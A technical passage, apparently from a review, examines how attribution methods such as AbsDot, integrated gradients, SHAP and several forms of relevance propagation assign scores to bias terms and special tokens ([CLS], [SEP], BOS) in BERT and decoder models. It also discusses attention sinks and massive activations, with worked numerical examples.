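The explanation requires value biases that are long compared with the vectors of ordinary tokens. If $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}} + b$ is close to zero, $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$ can't be much longer than $b$, so leaving out a small value bias can raise [SEP]'s score only slightly.

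The closest measurement comes from Mickus and colleagues, who projected each of their four terms onto BERT's full vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did much the same for the contributions of single tokens. On about 900,000 tokens from European Parliament debates, the bias term accounted for up to 23 per cent of the output of pre-trained BERT-base, and in layer 11 it was the largest of the four. Biases are therefore large enough in total to affect a token's score.

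That doesn't establish that [SEP] cancels the value biases, because the bias term combines them with all the other biases and the published averages aren't given separately for [SEP]. A positive average also means that the biases tend to point along the full vector, whereas the explanation concerns heads in which [SEP] cancels them. The proportion was much lower in two versions of BERT fine-tuned for recognising names and answering questions. The example with the disproportionate [SEP] score came from a fine-tuned classifier, so 23 per cent may be too high for it.

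Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that in BERT-base, the value and output transformations of all heads together would leave a random vector with 88 per cent of its length, averaged over the layers. A very short [SEP] vector must therefore have a more specific cause than a general shrinking of all vectors. The bias may cancel it, or [SEP] may lie in directions that a head's value matrix erases. Each head has many such directions because it reduces 768 dimensions to 64. In the second case, $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$ is short even without the bias, so dropping the bias would not reveal a longer vector.

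[SEP] may be cancelling the biases of earlier layers rather than the value bias. By the middle layers, a method that carries vectors through the model has dropped all of those biases too. The normalisation biases are a good candidate, since Kovaleva and colleagues found two dimensions in which these biases are extreme in at least half of BERT-base's layers.

One forward pass would be enough to test the explanation for the value bias. For each head, one would compare the length of $b$ with the lengths of the tokens' own parts, and compute the cosine between $u_{\mathrm{[SEP]}}$ and $b$. In the heads that attend most to [SEP], the explanation predicts a cosine near −1 and similar lengths for [SEP], but not for ordinary words. Replacing $b$ with Oh and Schuler's accumulated bias vector would extend the test to the other biases.

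Testing a single model wouldn't be enough, because a cancellation in one copy of BERT might be absent from another trained from a different seed. In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) trained three Russian-to-English translation models that differed only in their random starting values, and tracked the length and direction of each term in two decompositions, both with a separate bias term. The three models often differed from one another as much as from models trained on other sets of languages. In one decomposition, the correlation between changes in the bias term's direction and changes in translation quality had a strength of 0.10 in one model and 0.41 in another. Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed 25 BERT-base models trained from different seeds, and a similar set would suit this test.

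### Whether AbsDot is justified

Modarressi and colleagues justify AbsDot by arguing that the bias combines with all the tokens' vectors and most affects those that are long and closely aligned with it. They considered using only the angle, but then a padding token whose vector has almost no length could receive a share of the bias. They add that other rules are possible and that AbsDot did well in preliminary tests.

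The argument about length is sensible, but the one about alignment doesn't explain why AbsDot uses the absolute value. In the two-token example, [SEP] points directly against the bias, and AbsDot gives it 88 per cent of the bias, which lowers its score by cancelling most of its vector. If [SEP] had pointed the same way as the bias, with a contribution of (0.72, 0), it would have received the same share and grown to (1.60, 0). AbsDot therefore undoes the cancellation between a token and the bias, but it also exaggerates tokens that reinforce the bias.

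The absolute value also affects [SEP]'s score. With signed shares, [SEP] gets 116 per cent of the bias in the example and the word gets −16 per cent. The vectors become (0.44, 0) and (−0.06, 0.20), and [SEP]'s share of the summed norms rises from 35 to 68 per cent.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing between the two by requiring that a group's score equal the sum of its members' scores. Suppose the tokenizer splits a word into two pieces that contribute 4 and −2, and the rest of the text contributes 2. With absolute shares, the pieces receive 50 and 25 per cent of the bias, or 75 per cent in total, but the same word treated as a single unit contributes 2 and receives 50 per cent. With signed shares, the word receives 50 per cent either way. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their method, only signed shares meet this requirement. AbsDot uses absolute values in the same way, so its score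 for a word can depend on how the tokenizer split it.

Signed shares become enormous when the contributions nearly cancel, because the sum in the denominator is then close to zero. Yang and colleagues therefore switch to absolute shares in such cases. Their AOPC was best when they switched only rarely, and it declined as they switched more often. This is mild evidence against AbsDot, though Yang and colleagues were dividing the remainder at each ReLU, not whole bias vectors.

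A decomposition needs such a rule even without bias terms. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) decomposes decoder models whose equations contain no bias terms, but it still has to divide each feed-forward neuron's output among the tokens. It does this with a softmax over the tokens' contributions to the neuron's input. On Llama 2 13B, masking the tokens that DePass scored highest reduced the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradient- or attention-based methods. But softmax gives every token a positive share, even one that contributed nothing. If one token in a text of 100 contributes 2 and the others contribute 0, that token gets only 7 per cent of the neuron's output, whereas the line through the origin in DecompX would give it all of the output.

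A stricter justification would tie each rule for handling the bias to an intervention on the model. In the two-token example, setting the whole value vector of [SEP] to zero moves the head's output by 0.08, which is the norm for [SEP] when the value bias stays with the token. Removing only the part that comes from [SEP] and leaving the bias in place moves the output by 0.72, which is the norm under NoBias. Each of these two conventions therefore correctly measures the effect of a specific intervention. Blocking attention to [SEP] gives the word all the attention and moves the output by 1.38, more than under any of the conventions, while the bias doesn't change. The AbsDot score of 0.16 would be correct only if removing [SEP] also removed 88 per cent of the bias, and none of these interventions does that.

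## Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient-based methods do not need a rule for dividing up the bias terms, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Their scores for special tokens depend on other choices, above all the input used for comparison. In relevance propagation, one must again choose how to divide up the biases.

### Gradient times input

The simplest of these methods multiplies each entry of a token's input vector by the derivative of the class score with respect to that entry, and adds up the products:

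$$s_k = \sum_i x_{k,i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{k,i}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the input vector of token $k$ and $y_c$ is the score of class $c$. If $y_c$ were a linear function of the input vectors, $s_k$ would equal the drop in $y_c$ from replacing $x_k$ with zeros. A transformer isn't linear, so the method extrapolates from the effect of a tiny change in $x_k$ to the effect of a large one.

The score grows with the length of the input vector. If two tokens have the same gradient and their vectors point the same way, the token whose vector is twice as long gets twice the score. [CLS] starts with the same vector in every text, but its score still varies because the other tokens affect its gradient.

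[SEP] can get too low a gradient score because softmax is nearly flat when attention is close to 0 or 1. Suppose an idle head gives [SEP] a share $a$ of its attention, the value vector of [SEP] is zero, and the average value vector of the other tokens is $\bar v$. The head outputs $(1-a)\bar v$, which changes at the rate $-a(1-a)\bar v$ as the query-key score for [SEP] rises. With $a = 0.99$, the rate is only $-0.0099\,\bar v$, yet blocking attention to [SEP] would raise the output from $0.01\,\bar v$ to $\bar v$. The gradient therefore captures very little of how much [SEP] reduces the head's output.

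The way a study reduces the products to one number can also raise the score of [SEP]. Wu and Ong used the L2 norm, which is the length of the vector of products, instead of the sum. If the products are (3, −3) for [SEP] and (2, 1) for "meaningful", the sums are 0 and 3 but the lengths are 4.2 and 2.2, so [SEP] ranks first although its two effects cancel. A length is also never negative, so it can't show whether a token supports or opposes the class. Modarressi and colleagues used lengths of this kind as the standard when they tested GlobEnc.

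### Baselines in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduces the extrapolation problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_i (x_{k,i} - x'_{k,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{k,i}}\, dt$$

Integrated gradients gives each token a score, and these scores add up to the model's class score for the text minus its class score for the baseline. The method computes each token's score by multiplying by the difference between the token's vector and its replacement in the baseline. If the baseline keeps [CLS] and [SEP], this difference is zero for both tokens, so their scores are zero however much the model relies on them.

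The choice of baseline can change the scores even when the model, the text and the total attribution stay the same. Suppose the class score is the product of two numbers, 1 for [CLS] and 2 for a word, so that it equals 2. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives each a score of 1. If the baseline keeps [CLS] at 1 and sets only the word to zero, [CLS] gets 0 and the word gets 2.

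Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial from a software library of attribution methods, explains how a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering finds the start and end of an answer. Its baseline replaces every word of the question and the passage with the padding token but keeps [CLS] and both [SEP] tokens. The scores for the whole input vectors are therefore exactly zero for these three tokens, so the first heatmaps can't show whether the model relies on them.

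The tutorial then scores the word, segment and position vectors that make up BERT's input separately. For the segment vectors, the baseline assigns every token to the first segment. Both [SEP] tokens are among the five tokens with the highest segment scores for the end of the answer. The first [SEP] is there because the code mistakenly starts the second segment one token too early, while BERT normally counts this [SEP] as part of the question. With the usual numbering, it would match the baseline, so its segment score would be zero.

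Even when a special token scores zero at the input, its position can have a high score in a hidden layer. Captum also calculates scores for each of BERT's twelve layers, using a related method called layer conductance. In these layers, the vector at [SEP] contains information from other positions, so it differs between the real text and the padded text.

If the user doesn't set a baseline, Captum uses zeros, and token 0 in BERT's vocabulary is the padding token. This default replaces [CLS] and [SEP] with padding, along with the words, so these special tokens can get large scores.

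Keeping the special tokens in the baseline works better for finding which words distinguish a text from an empty one with the same special tokens. Without them, the path begins at an input unlike any BERT was trained on, and a large score for [CLS] may mostly reflect how badly the model works when [CLS] is missing. The experiments that removed BOS from models always trained with it had the same problem. But when the special tokens are kept, they score zero because they are identical in the input and the baseline, which is no evidence that they are unimportant. The choice of baseline could also explain part of the contrast Kancharla found between integrated gradients, which highlighted words, and rollout, which often highlighted [CLS].

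### Tokens that Shapley methods never remove

Shapley values come from game theory, and SHAP estimates them for machine-learning models. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens that the method can remove, and $y_c(S)$ the class score when only the tokens in $S$ remain from that set. The score of token $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[y_c(S \cup \{k\}) - y_c(S)\big]$$

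This is the average change from adding token $k$, over all orders of adding the tokens. A token that the method never removes isn't in $N$, so it gets no attribution. Its effect is present in every $y_c(S)$, including the score for the empty set from which the explanation starts. In the product example, the word gets 2 if [CLS] is always present, and the word and [CLS] get 1 each if the method can remove both.

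In SHAP's *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model*, for example, the code splits each altered text at the [SEP] marker and passes the two halves to the tokenizer, which adds the special tokens again. The model always receives these tokens, whatever SHAP has masked. The marker must also stay in the text, because the code needs exactly two halves.

If a method removes special tokens, Shapley values can account for redundancy between two [SEP] tokens, which removing one token at a time misses. When either token is enough to raise the class score from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of one half, because it raises the score only in the half of orderings where it is added before the other.

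### Relevance propagation and its bias rule

Relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and works backward. A neuron $j$ in a linear layer has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $z_i$ are its inputs, $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_j$ the bias. If the neuron has relevance $R_j$, its inputs receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

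where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each input's share is its contribution divided by the whole of $z_j$, including the bias. When the bias isn't zero, the inputs' shares don't add up to 1, and the bias absorbs the difference.

If a word contributes 3 to a neuron, [SEP] contributes 1 and the bias contributes −2, the neuron's value is 2. In this example, its relevance is also assumed to be 2. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to treat the bias: let it absorb relevance, leave it out of the rule, or distribute its relevance equally among the inputs.

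| Treatment of the bias | Word | [SEP] | Bias | Total for the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias absorbs its share | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Bias left out, tokens rescaled | 1.5 | 0.5 | – | 2 |
| Bias split equally | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Under the standard rule, the tokens receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the bias receives −2, which offsets the excess. Rescaling halves both token scores, so their proportions stay the same. The equal split reduces [SEP]'s relevance to zero.

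Rescaling can still change the ranking when there is more than one neuron. Suppose we add a second neuron with no bias, to which the word contributes 1 and [SEP] contributes 2.5, and its relevance equals its value of 3.5. Under the standard rule, the word's total relevance is 4 and [SEP]'s is 3.5. With rescaling, the word's total is 2.5 and [SEP]'s is 3, because the correction applies only to the first neuron, where the word contributed more than [SEP].

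Rescaling gives the same result as the signed shares of Yang and colleagues, so it also becomes unstable when the tokens' contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a bias of 2, the rescaled scores are about 603 and −601.

The variant that Wu and Ong used, called αβ-LRP, treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward*, which compares backward attribution methods, restates the rule with the bias in the denominator for its own sign:

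$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{[z_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [z_k w_{kj}]^+ + [b_j]^+} - \beta\, \frac{[z_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [z_k w_{kj}]^- + [b_j]^-} \right) R_j$$

The brackets keep only the positive or only the negative part, with the negative part written as a positive number, and $\epsilon$ is omitted here. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the bias again absorbs the relevance the rule assigns to it. In the first neuron above, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ give the word 1.5 and [SEP] 0.5, as rescaling does. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the word gets 3, [SEP] gets 1 and the bias gets −2, as under the standard rule. The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore determines how much the bias inflates the token scores. Wu and Ong then summed the absolute values of the relevances in each token's vector, so their LRP scores also have no sign.

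The standard rule is closely related to NoBias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of LRP that treats attention weights and standard deviations as constants. It passes relevance back unchanged through activation functions, which is equivalent to using a straight line through the origin, as DecompX does. With these rules and a negligible $\epsilon$, LRP gives each token the same score as DecompX without biases, but calculates it from the output back to the input. The large score for [SEP] that Modarressi and colleagues saw without biases should therefore also appear in an LRP heatmap of the same classifier.

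Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the model's output only if all the biases are zero, and suggest using this to check an implementation. One can set the biases to zero, rerun the model and compare the sum of the scores with the output. In the unaltered model, the difference between the two shows how much relevance the biases absorbed in total, but not which tokens' scores changed as a result.

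### Why layer normalisation breaks conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, used the fact that gradient times input is itself a form of relevance propagation. It gives input $i$ the share

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{x_i}{y_j}$$

of the relevance of output $j$. They could therefore check each part of a transformer for conservation, which means that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance entering it. Layer normalisation, without its learned factors and bias, failed badly:

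$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the small constant the layer adds to the variance. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer.

Normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling every entry of the input leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient along the input vector is therefore almost zero. The gradient-times-input scores of all the entries add up to this gradient. Individual entries can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

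This can give [SEP] a negative score even if the token adds nothing in the direction the classifier uses. In a simplified example, normalisation divides a vector by its length. A word contributes (3, 0) and [SEP] contributes (0, 4), so the sum is (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The class score is the first entry, 0.6.

| Measure | Word | [SEP] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
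| Gradient times input, length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in class score after removing the token | 0.6 | −0.4 | – |

Ali and colleagues proposed the remedy in the second row, treating both the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants when calculating the gradient. The scores then add up to the output apart from the biases, and the word's score matches the effect of removing it. But the remedy misses the effect of [SEP], which lowers the class score by making the vector longer. In this example, ordinary gradient times input comes closer for [SEP], so conservation doesn't guarantee a more accurate score for a special token.

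The remedy clearly improves the ranking of words. Ali and colleagues started with a text made only of "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, highest-scored first, while measuring the average probability of the correct class. A higher average means a better ranking.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
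| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Standard deviation held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the normalisation. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' finding that almost no gradient reached the input through attention weights and standard deviations in their SST-2 classifier. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither reports the effect on [CLS] or [SEP] separately.

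The corrected scores added up to totals much closer to the models' outputs than ordinary gradient times input scores did. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases in the linear layers, which their method doesn't assign to any token.

### Softmax as a hidden bias

If a method holds the attention weights constant, [SEP] in an idle head receives relevance only through its short value vector, and none for drawing attention away from other tokens. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to propagate relevance through the attention weights too. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, the method gives each half the relevance. The weight's half passes back through softmax and is then split equally between the query and the key.

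Softmax has no learned bias, but it behaves as if it had one. If all $N$ of its inputs are zero, it still outputs $1/N$ for each token. Achtibat and colleagues call this a "virtual bias" and let it absorb relevance:

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input to softmax for token $i$, and $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight. The virtual bias exists even in models such as Llama, which have few learned biases.

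Suppose the attention scores are 2 for [SEP] and 0 for a word, so softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Because the value vector of [SEP] is short, its attention weight has a relevance of only 0.1, while the word's weight has 0.9. The rule assigns −1.56 to the score for [SEP] and 0 to the score for the word, and the hidden bias absorbs 2.56. Half of the −1.56 goes to the key of [SEP] and half to the query at the attending position. The negative relevance makes sense because a stronger match with [SEP] would draw attention away from the useful word.

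However, the division between the two tokens depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 2 from both inputs leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the word now gets −1.56 and [SEP] gets 0. The next step assigns the difference to the key bias if the shift comes from that bias, but leaves it with the tokens if the shift comes from something their own vectors share.

In perturbation tests, AttnLRP did better than the method of Ali and colleagues, which later papers call CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues scored each method by the area between two curves, one from removing the most relevant tokens first and the other from removing the least relevant first. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and ordinary gradient times input 0.12.

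You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion for BERT in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They masked one token at a time and correlated the resulting changes in the class score with the attribution scores. They also calculated the difference between the two removal orders. The table shows their results for short film reviews.

| Method | Correlation with single removals | Difference between removal orders |
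|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Single removals themselves | 1.00 | 0.78 |

AttnLRP scores slightly higher in the last column, but its correlation is much lower. Its high score for removal orders therefore doesn't mean that each token's score reflects the effect of removing that token. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two LRP methods had almost the same correlation, 0.25 and 0.26. The figure for integrated gradients needs some caution, because You and colleagues rescaled each set of scores to sum to one. When the original sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every score and of the correlation.

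You and colleagues then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's layers. Changing layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation on the short reviews from 0.22 to 0.55, but changing layers 1 to 5 raised it only to 0.26. The upper group overlaps with layers 6 to 10, where BERT attends most heavily to [SEP]. Relevance passing through softmax in idle heads could be part of the problem, but the study doesn't give separate results for [SEP].

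The position vector, which the model combines with the word vector, is another source of error. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding and so lose relevance that belongs to structure and position. For most words, one could separate the relevance of the word from that of its position by moving the word. But [CLS] always comes first in BERT, so its identity and position can't vary independently, and a single score for its input vector combines the relevance of both.

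### The subject-verb benchmark

Arras and colleagues tested several of these methods on subject-verb agreement, where grammar identifies the subject as the word that should matter. A model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the method explains the difference between the two scores. The benchmark has almost 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so a model can't succeed by matching the verb to the nearest noun. The researchers counted only sentences that the model got right.

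They also included ALTI-Logit, which extends ALTI to give scores for a particular output. It splits the output score into contributions from the attention blocks and feed-forward networks of every layer. It traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens but leaves each feed-forward contribution separate, so a special token gets no score for information that reaches the output through a feed-forward network. Arras and colleagues adapted the method to Llama but not to BERT, whose layers apply their operations in a different order.

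The table gives the percentage of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Length of the gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
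| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

No method is best on all three model families, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. AttnLRP does well on BERT and Llama, while ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2. On BERT-base, the gradient's length, an unsigned score, does as well as AttnLRP and far better than gradient times input. On GPT-2 small, gradient times input does slightly worse than random scores. This is consistent with the breakdown in layer normalisation, but the benchmark didn't test the cause.

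The figures for BERT aren't directly comparable with the others because its inputs are longer. Arras and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer and vocabulary cause this. A more obvious reason is that BERT receives the whole sentence, which averages 30 tokens, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the part before the verb, which averages 11.

AttnLRP beats ordinary LRP on BERT here, but You et al. found the reverse when they compared the scores with the effects of removing single tokens. The two evaluations use different tasks and standards. This benchmark rewards a method for pointing to the subject, without measuring how much the model's output changes when the subject or any other token is removed. If BERT had gathered information about the subject at [SEP] and read it from there, a high score for [SEP] would be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

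Even the best methods place most of the positive relevance outside the subject. On BERT-base, AttnLRP places 26 per cent of it on the subject, and ordinary LRP places 21 per cent. Arras and colleagues don't report how much of the rest falls on [CLS] and [SEP].

Their published heatmaps are all for Llama 3.2 1B and show the five sentences with the largest differences between the two verb forms. AttnLRP assigns relevance mostly to the subject, while ALTI-Logit assigns high relevance to both the subject and the beginning-of-sequence token.

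## Beginning-of-sequence tokens in decoder language models

Llama models have none of the bias terms that complicate a decomposition of BERT. Their normalisation, called RMSNorm, only divides a vector $h$ with $d$ entries by its length and rescales it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Llama 3.2 1B uses RMSNorm, which subtracts no mean and adds no constant, and its attention and feed-forward layers have no bias terms either. Token scores from relevance propagation can therefore add up to the model's output, with no bias contribution left to distribute among the tokens. BOS can still get a high score, as it did in the ALTI-Logit heatmaps for this model, because a token that every position can attend to can act as a bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink in GPT-2 partly to a learned query bias, but models without that bias also form sinks.

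### A constant vector with a variable weight

Because BOS can attend only to itself, its value vector $v_0$ in a given head is the same for every text. The head's output at a later position $i$ is

$$o_i = (1-\alpha_{i0})\,\tilde o_i + \alpha_{i0}\, v_0$$

where $\alpha_{i0}$ is the attention from position $i$ to BOS and $\tilde o_i$ is what the head would output if position $i$ couldn't attend to BOS. *Model Whisper* (2025) derives this formula for the first layer of a model with a learned vector in front of the text. It also holds for BOS in later layers, because softmax always divides the remaining attention among the other tokens in the same proportions.

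An ordinary bias adds the same vector at every position, whereas BOS adds its vector $v_0$ in varying amounts and also scales down what the head collected from the text, $\tilde o_i$. Suppose $\tilde o_i$ is 2 and $v_0$ is 0.1, both along the direction that later layers use. With half the attention on BOS, the head outputs 1.05, of which BOS supplies 0.05, or 5 per cent. With 90 per cent of the attention on BOS, the output falls to 0.29, of which BOS supplies 0.09, or 31 per cent. Its share rises more than sixfold, although its contribution grows by only 0.04.

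The text determines how much attention BOS receives, because $\alpha_{i0}$ depends on the query at position $i$ and on the keys of the other tokens. A method that holds attention weights constant attributes $\alpha_{i0}v_0$ to BOS but does not attribute the value of $\alpha_{i0}$ to any token. The score for BOS can therefore differ between two film reviews because their words differ.

[CLS] and [SEP] in BERT can attend to the whole text, so a large score for [SEP] in layer 8 might partly reflect a word that [SEP] attended to in layer 3. BOS in a decoder can attend only to itself, so it carries no information about the text that follows. Markers that come after the text, such as one that closes the user's turn, can attend to it as [SEP] does. A fixed system prompt right after BOS carries no information about the later text either, because its tokens can attend only to other fixed tokens.

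Rollout is even less suitable for decoders than for BERT. In BERT, [SEP] attends slightly to the words, which limits how much weight it can accumulate, but a decoder's BOS token attends only to itself. If every position in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token its average share of 70.8 per cent in all 32 layers, rollout that weights attention and the residual connection equally would leave $(1-0.354)^{32}$ of the weight on the text, which is less than a millionth.

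### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few extremely large values in the hidden vectors of decoder models. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer are massive. The largest is about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median. These massive values occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

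To test what these values do, the researchers changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
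| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. The models depend on the massive activations but not on their small differences between texts, as one would expect of a bias.

For a BOS token in first position, replacing the values with their average changes nothing, because they are the same for every text. The experiment is more informative about ordinary first words and full stops, whose vectors could have carried information about the text. RMSNorm helps explain why they carry so little. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. In a vector of 4,096 entries, RMSNorm scales them to about 55 and −33 and shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. The token's query, key and value vectors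 then depend almost entirely on the two large entries.

Sun and colleagues also examined what these tokens add to other positions. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", they separated the contribution of "Summer" and the first full stop from that of the other tokens. The contribution of these two tokens was nearly identical at every position and looked similar for other inputs, so they describe it as an implicit bias.

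*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea from a few numbers to the token's whole vector. After normalisation, the entries of a sink token's vector in Llama 2 7B have a variance of about 0.0001 across texts, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. Replacing the vector with a stored average left performance unchanged. Their compression method sets the sink token's activations to zero and inserts stored key and value vectors in the later layers.

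Once stored, these vectors are parameters of the model and no longer belong to an input token. An attribution method could therefore attribute the same computation to BOS or to a bias term, depending only on how a programmer wrote the model.

The token that takes this role varies between models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B the first full stop has massive activations when the text starts without BOS, but not when BOS comes first. Leaving out BOS could therefore move a high score to a full stop. The paper also reports that Llama 2 responds to the first position but not to BOS itself. Kiya and colleagues later found that in Llama 2 7B and other models, BOS still acts as an attention sink when moved to the 16th position, so BOS itself may matter in Llama 2 as well. A BOS token in that position can also attend to the words before it, so its vectors may vary.

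Attention sinks don't require massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained.

### Taking attention or adding a vector

BOS could be useful because of the vector it adds or because it takes attention away from other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* separates the two effects by training small Llama-style models with extra learned vectors. A token counts as a sink here if it receives more than 30 per cent of a head's attention on average.

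| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition (%) | Heads with a sink on the first text token (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Key and value in each head | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Key in each head, value fixed at zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Value in each head, no key | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

A key with a value of zero adds nothing to the head's output, but it replaces the first token as the attention sink without hurting performance. When this key had a fixed value vector of length 20 instead, only 1.5 per cent of heads still had a sink on it, and 25.9 per cent had one on the first token. Sinks in these small models seem to serve more to absorb spare attention than to add a constant to the output.

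Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit key and value added to each head, and its massive activations disappeared without any loss of performance. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey, concludes that adding this key and value also eliminates the sink. In the experiments in the table above, however, the sink moved to the added key. A heatmap of the input would no longer show it, because the added key isn't a token.

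Larger models may also use the vector that BOS adds, since shrinking the first token's value vector made Llama 3.1 8B's predictions worse. But heavy attention to BOS isn't a sign that a head is important. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off single heads in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the deeper layers, the heads that attended most to BOS tended to affect the score least, though some of them may still matter for other kinds of text.

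### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, found that a method that looks beyond attention weights can still give BOS substantial credit, even if BOS adds only short vectors. The ADAG system traces which feed-forward neurons contributed to a model's output, groups neurons with similar roles, and uses other language models to describe each group. To find which tokens activated a neuron, it multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the neuron's activation, holding the attention weights and the divisor in RMSNorm constant.

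The researchers picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the model on the first 1,000 documents of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with each document cut to 128 tokens. For each neuron, they kept the 20 texts with the strongest activations, both positive and negative, and calculated the token scores. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to the BOS token.

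Arora and colleagues suspect that the attention sink is responsible, because neurons in later layers depend on attention to get information from distant tokens. They didn't test this hypothesis, and they left BOS out of the input scores in all their experiments.

The sink is probably only part of the explanation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure the first token's share of a layer in the base version of this model at only about 16 per cent when they account for vector length. A share of that size can still grow over many layers, as it does in rollout. BOS also contributes the same vector in a given head each time, so its contributions may reinforce one another while those of different words partly cancel. No one has measured how much either effect contributes.

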